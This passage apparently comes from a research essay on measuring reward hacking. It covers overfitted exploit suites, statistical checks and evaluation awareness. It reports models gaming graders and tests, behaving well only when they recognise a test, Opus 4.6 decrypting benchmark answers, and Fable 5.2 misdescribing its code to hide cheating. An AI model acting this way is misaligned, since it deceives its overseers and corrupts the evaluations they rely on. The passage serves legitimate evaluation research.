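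A custodian can publish much evidence of a suite's quality without revealing any task. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends that evaluators give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. OpenAI asks that reports explain how evaluators checked for problems that could invalidate a result, such as reward hacking or refusals. For an exploit suite, useful evidence would include how often human judges agree with the automatic judge, how often careless code triggers a flaw without any intent to cheat, and how many tasks without a flaw the model solves. Scores for a few public models would help too, because other researchers know how those models behave on open suites.

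None of these measures lets a developer contest a particular verdict, so a custodian could appoint a reviewer to hear appeals. The developer would say which kind of behaviour it considers legitimate, and the reviewer would read the relevant transcripts and decide whether the custodian had applied its definition correctly. The developer would learn the outcome but not see the transcripts. The custodian should limit the number of appeals, because each decision reveals a little about the suite.

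Custody also doesn't prevent a developer from building a close imitation of the suite from its published description and tuning against that. If the imitation covers a wide range of flaws, this may produce a countermeasure that really works. But it would be misleading for the developer to present the outside score as a test on unfamiliar exploits, and only someone with access to the company's records could check that claim. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with such access could compare the training tasks with the secret suite and count the developer's internal checks, as long as it told the developer nothing about the suite.

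## Detecting that a suite no longer measures reward hacking

The most direct way to check whether a suite still measures reward hacking is to build a new one to the same specification and run the same model on both. If the model hacks much more often on the new suite, its score on the old one no longer predicts how it will handle new exploits. Researchers have made this comparison for image and maths benchmarks, but the results are harder to interpret for exploit suites because these contain few exploit types and current models often recognise when they are being tested.

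### Comparing the old suite with a fresh one

Suppose a model trained with a countermeasure hacks in 3% of episodes on 12 old exploit types and in 14% on 12 fresh ones. Whether chance could explain the gap of 11 points depends on how much the rates vary between exploit types. If their standard deviation, pooled over the two suites, is 12 points, the standard error of the gap is

12 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 4.9 points

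and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 points. The old score is very probably too low, but the team can't tell whether it is off by two points or by twenty.

The team should also look at the rate for each fresh type, because an average of 14% could mean that the model does somewhat worse on all of them, or that it hacks every time on one and about 6% of the time on the other 11. In the second case, the countermeasure may have a single gap that the old suite happened to miss.

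A small gap is weak evidence that the old suite still works. With 12 types in each suite, even a true gap of 11 points would produce a statistically significant result in only about six out of ten comparisons. All figures in the table use the same assumed spread between types.

| Exploit types in each suite | Standard error of the gap, in points | True gap with an 80% chance of detection, in points |
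|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.9 | 14 |
| 24 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 48 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 96 | 1.7 | 5 |

The fresh suite may elicit more hacking than the old one, so the team again needs the untreated model's rates on both. If that model hacks in 30% of episodes on the old suite and 36% on the fresh one, subtracting its 6-point rise leaves 5 of the 11 points unexplained.

But simple subtraction can mislead when one of the rates is close to zero. In the bell-curve model of difficulty from the ImageNet study, a change that moves the untreated model from 30% to 36% moves the treated model from 3% to only 4.3%, which would leave nearly 10 points of its 11-point rise unexplained. For difficulty to explain the whole rise, the untreated model would have to hack in about 61% of episodes on the fresh suite. Nobody knows which scale is right for exploit suites, so a careful team would report both results.

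Ideally, the team builds both suites at the start, like the matched pairs recommended for public benchmarks. It could write 24 exploit types, randomly choose 12 for regular use and withhold the other 12. A permutation test can then show how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the suites. The team computes the gap for each of the 2.7 million ways to divide the 24 measured rates into two halves, and counts how many are at least as large as the real one.

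### What causes a gap

A gap between results on the old suite and a fresh one can come from selecting methods through repeated checks on the old suite, from training on environments that resemble it, or from evaluation awareness, if the model recognises the old suite as a test more easily than the fresh one. Each cause calls for a different response. A team that has overfitted through selection mostly needs tests with new exploit types, but if the model recognises tests, the team needs more realistic ones.

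The team can use the check log to test whether selection caused the gap between the old and fresh suites. It chose its first variant before seeing any scores, so that variant should show little or no gap, and the final winner should show the largest. If the first variant, like the winner, hacks 11 points more on the fresh suite, repeated checks can't be the cause. The team can also rerun the winner on the old suite with new episodes. If its hacking rate rises from 3% to 5%, luck in the sampled episodes made the original rate about 2 points too low.

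The best way to test whether training on look-alike environments caused the gap is to retrain the model without them. If they caused it, hacking should rise on the old suite and change little on the fresh one. When retraining costs too much, the team can add some new problems that contain the old flaws to the fresh suite. A model that has learned to avoid only the old flaws will do well on these problems and badly on the ones with new flaws. But a variant that was chosen because it suited the old exploit types would show the same pattern, so the team has to interpret this result together with the log.

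The team tests for evaluation awareness by changing the cues that suggest a test while keeping the task the same. For example, it can tell the model that the environment is a benchmark, or remove details that look staged.

| Comparison | Selection through repeated checks | Look-alike training | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variant and winner | Gap mainly in the winner | Gap in every variant trained on those tasks | Gap in both, if both recognise the old suite |
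| Retraining without look-alike tasks | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks if those tasks taught the model to recognise tests |
| New problems with old flaws | Low hacking if the variant suits the flaws, higher if it suits the particular problems | Low hacking | Depends on how artificial the problems look |
| Adding or removing signs of a test | Little change | Little change | Hacking rate changes |

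More than one cause can be at work, and look-alike training may itself teach a model to recognise tests.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reports that the model behaved almost perfectly on several tests of misalignment and often remarked that it was in a test. One suite uses fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can get its way by harmful means, such as blackmail or framing a user for a crime. The model took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts, whereas earlier Claude models and several rivals had consistently crossed ethical lines. The suite tests misalignment in general and not reward hacking, but a very low hacking rate raises the same question of whether the model behaves well or has recognized the test.

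Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested or refused to go along with the scenario in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. In the UK AI Security Institute's own scenarios, the model remarked unprompted on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being evaluated. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the model's low deception rate.

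Counting such remarks misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words, so Anthropic intervened in the model's internal activity. Researchers can find directions in this activity that correspond to concepts and push the activity away from a direction while the model runs. Anthropic chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. It found some of them by comparing the model's activity on contrasting sentences, such as one stating that a scenario is fictional and one stating that it is real. It then suppressed each direction in turn on 100 scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave.

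| Condition | Misaligned actions in 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unmodified | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, random directions suppressed | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5, test-recognition directions suppressed | At most 8 or 9, and mostly 0 to 5 |
| Sonnet 4, unmodified | About 11 |

Some of the misbehaviour came back. Suppressing ten random directions caused no misbehaviour, which is evidence against the idea that any strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete files that incriminated it and never mentioned a test. It deleted them when one of the non-random directions was suppressed, so unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the original refusal.

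The figure of 8 or 9 is the highest of 14 rates from the same 100 scenarios, so it slightly overestimates the effect of that one direction (the winner's curse). But suppression may have left some awareness in place, in which case the figure would underestimate the full effect. Anthropic adds that the directions might mix test recognition with ethical restraint, although the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour.

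Anthropic concludes that awareness explains part of the model's good behaviour, but how much depends on the suite. On the 100 scenarios, suppressing the most effective direction raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour most of the way to Sonnet 4's. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression produced only one or a few misaligned actions, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. On a third set, about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Most of the improvement on the last two suites therefore looks real.

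A model can recognise a test without planning to deceive anyone. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. The motive makes little difference when predicting behaviour outside tests, because that reminder will be missing there either way.

### Where the awareness came from

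Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that training on environments similar to the alignment tests had probably caused Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. On this account, a model rewarded for behaving well in contrived dilemmas can learn either to behave well generally or to recognise such dilemmas and behave well only in them. Both raise the reward, so training does not favour the one developers want.

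Anthropic's evidence fits this quite well. The company doesn't claim to know everything that caused the behaviour, but expects that it is related to expanding safety training to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests. Internal signs of test recognition grew stronger during training. When Anthropic searched transcripts from the later stages, the remarks about being in a test came largely from environments that dealt with high-stakes alignment problems. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, also says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that, as he understands it, the awareness came mostly from alignment training.

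But models can become aware of tests without any such training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, which included no alignment environments. During this stage, the share of alignment-test episodes in which the model mentioned alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

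The o3 result weakens the inference that an aware model was trained on look-alike environments, but o3 behaved differently from Sonnet 4.5. In many of o3's test environments, misaligned actions stayed about as common as before or became more common. Sonnet 4.5 was aware and behaved almost perfectly, a combination that training on similar dilemmas would explain more easily. Only a developer can test this directly, by training two copies of a model, one with the look-alike environments and one without.

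A drop in this awareness after further training is hard to interpret. In one OpenAI environment, an agent records measurements that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. Between the end of that training stage and the released o3, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors, which OpenAI calls metagaming, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or just to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish these two explanations.

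A team tuning a countermeasure can repeat the Sonnet 4.5 problem on a small scale. If the team reads transcripts and then writes training tasks with the same flaws, the model may learn to recognise the team's planted flaws. OpenAI describes a similar cycle at larger scale, in which developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests, then try to improve scores on those tests.

### The suite that Anthropic stopped reporting in full

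When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it chose not to report full results on the blackmail suite. The model had shown clear signs of recognising a test in all three of the suite's families of scenarios. Because the suite "only consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios", Anthropic expected the model to be aware of the test even when it did not say so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in similar real situations (system card, quoted in Willison 2025).

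Here the developer lost confidence in the suite, for a reason closely related to the problem with 12 exploit types. Tens of thousands of prompts give a precise rate, but a model that has learned to recognise three scenarios can recognise nearly all of those prompts. Withholding the numbers was reasonable, but publishing them with a warning would have let readers compare Haiku 4.5 with earlier models.

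Anthropic tried to make its automated audits more realistic for Sonnet 4.5. A second model read each message before it reached the model under test and could reject anything that looked obviously staged. This filtering reduced evaluation awareness by only about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and planted flaws

Findings from November 2026 raise the same concern about reward hacking itself. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of environments with planted flaws. The model cheated almost 0% of the time on nearly every environment. It averaged about 10% overall, with most of the cheating in two environments. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged about 30%.

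The writer then took an environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line at the top of the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The task and its flaw were the same each time, so the difference must come from how each model reacts to the line.

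Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task with a flaw that nobody had planted for the experiment. The task, from a set of programming and system jobs called TerminalBench 4.0, was to make a program faster, and peralice had raised the target so that honest work would not easily reach it. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the function that the grader timed and tailored its optimisations to the test data. peralice judges that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders, overclaims and lies about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The difference seems to be in how often it exploits flaws that are recognisably planted.

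The writer calls all of this "very tentative". The work took a couple of days and covered one line added to one environment and one task with an unplanted flaw. An instruction about a benchmark might also make a model more careful in general, without any belief that someone is checking for cheating. The results do not show that Anthropic tuned the model on this benchmark, because a model could learn to spot planted flaws from any large collection of them.

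If the finding holds up, it weakens the fresh-suite comparison. A model that can tell planted flaws from accidental ones will rarely hack on either an old or a fresh suite of planted flaws. The two scores would match, and the team would wrongly conclude that the old suite still works. A fresh suite therefore needs some tasks with accidental flaws, such as public benchmark tasks whose graders turned out to be faulty.

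The added line can reveal an effect of awareness only in environments where the model still hacks without it, because a hacking rate of 0% cannot fall. Where the rate is already 0%, the team has to do the opposite and make the task look more like ordinary work.

Reviewers also need to check what a model did, not what it reports. Fable 5.2 described some of its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, which was enough to hide what the code did. When the graders marked these attempts as cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders because the model's explanations sounded honest.

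In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) complains that developers publish more about how common evaluation awareness is than about its effect on behaviour. Anthropic uses tools that read the model's internal activity to rate whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The rating was high in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

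The share of episodes influenced by test awareness puts only loose bounds on how often a model would hack without that awareness. Suppose a model hacks in 3% of episodes on an exploit suite, and awareness influences its choices in another 43%. If awareness only ever reduces hacking, the rate without it could be anywhere from 3% to 46%. Running the same environments with stronger and weaker signs of a test would narrow that range.

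### The missing study

No published study appears to have rebuilt a heavily used reward-hacking suite to its original specification and run the same models on both versions. The closest case is Anthropic's reward-hacking tests, which it first reported for the Claude 4 models and revised for Sonnet 4.5. Rates were consistently higher on the new versions, but the comparison between models did not change. Anthropic advises readers to rely on that comparison more than on the absolute numbers.

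The pattern resembles the one in the rebuilt image benchmarks, but it is little evidence of adaptive overfitting, because Anthropic designed most of the new versions to provoke hacking more strongly. In one test, which uses programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic kept the same tasks but stopped running them inside its coding tool, Claude Code. Parts of Claude Code had made models less likely to hack, so this change alone would raise the rates.

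The separate results are more informative:

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems that had led earlier models to hack | 14% | 1% |
| Environments from the training distribution | 13% | 2% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hack | 28% | 20% |
| Impossible tasks, without that instruction | 70% | 53% |

Sonnet 4.5 improved greatly on the first two tests but only moderately on the impossible tasks. The coding problems come from the training distribution, so neither of the first two tests is truly held out for evaluating a countermeasure. Anthropic also chose the coding problems because earlier Claude models, including Sonnet 4, had hacked on them. Problems that expose one model's weaknesses will often expose fewer in the next, so this selection favours the newer model. The impossible tasks may simply be more tempting, and Anthropic says that all of these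 tests are meant to stress models and do not reflect hacking rates in real use. Still, a reader who saw only the first row would think that hacking had almost disappeared.

### When to retire a suite

The best time to decide when a suite will retire is before the first check. The team can set a maximum number of checks and stop when it reaches that number, whatever the scores look like. Waiting for a fresh suite to reveal a gap means that the team has probably already published scores that were too low. Some events should end a suite's use as a final test sooner:

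- A developer has read its transcripts and written training tasks in response.
- Its environments or solutions have appeared online.
- The model remarks on the test in more than a few episodes, or hacks much less when told about it.
- The best variants all score so close to zero that the suite can't separate them.
- A fresh suite gives a clearly higher rate that difficulty doesn't explain.

A hacking score of zero may mean only that the suite has stopped being informative. Suppose a model never hacks in 600 episodes covering 12 exploit types. If the episodes are independent, its hacking rate on those types is probably below 0.5%. But avoiding all 12 is compatible, at the 95% level, with exploiting up to 22% of new types. EvilGenie has stopped being informative in this way for the four frontier models Roth and colleagues tested on it.

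Encrypting the answers in a public suite does not reliably keep it usable. BrowseComp, for example, tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark's answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model could come across them while searching. In some cases, Opus 4.6 also worked out that it was being tested and decrypted the answers. Agents with internet access could do the same to a published exploit suite.

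The team can still use a retired suite for development or keep running it to check whether old exploits have returned.

### How to replace it

The replacement should follow the old suite's written specification, including how hard the tasks are, how visible the flaws are and what counts as a hack. Someone who did not develop the countermeasure should write it, possibly an outside custodian. Choosing environments by how often the current model hacks on them would repeat the issue with Anthropic's coding problems.

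Roth and colleagues provide a script that takes any task written in a common format called Harbor and adds the same kind of tempting folder as in their own suite, and software that records every access. A team could use the script to quickly turn other tasks into new environments, but these would all contain the same two flaws, so the team couldn't use them to test how a model handles a new flaw.

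The script also detects only the hacks that its authors planted. If an agent fools the grader some other way, the script records the attempt as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. This is a serious limitation for testing countermeasures, because a model that stops using one exploit may switch to one the script misses.

A suite can miss reward hacking when models switch to exploits it doesn't check for. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts individually. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning against it. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure, and four models cheated more after a warning. A suite that checked only for web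 searches would have overstated how well the instructions worked. Someone should therefore read a sample of transcripts from every fresh suite and look for exploits its designers did not anticipate.

A good replacement therefore combines new problems with old flaws, new types of exploit, and some tasks with accidental flaws. The team should report the hacking rate for each part separately. A low rate on the new problems and a high rate on the new exploit types suggest that the countermeasure works only on familiar flaws. If the rate is low on every planted flaw but high on the accidental ones, the model may have learned to recognise planted flaws, as Fable 5.2 seems to have done. Accidental flaws can also be subtler or more useful to the model than planted ones, so the team should test the untreated model on them too.

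Before retiring the old suite, the team should run the treated model, the untreated model and a few public models on both suites and publish all the scores so that readers can compare the two scales. The team should report results from the replacement as a new series, because continuing the old one can make a change of suite look like a change in the model. In the example at the start of this section, readers would see hacking jump from 3% to 14% even though the model was the same. If the replacement were easier, a useless countermeasure could appear to work.
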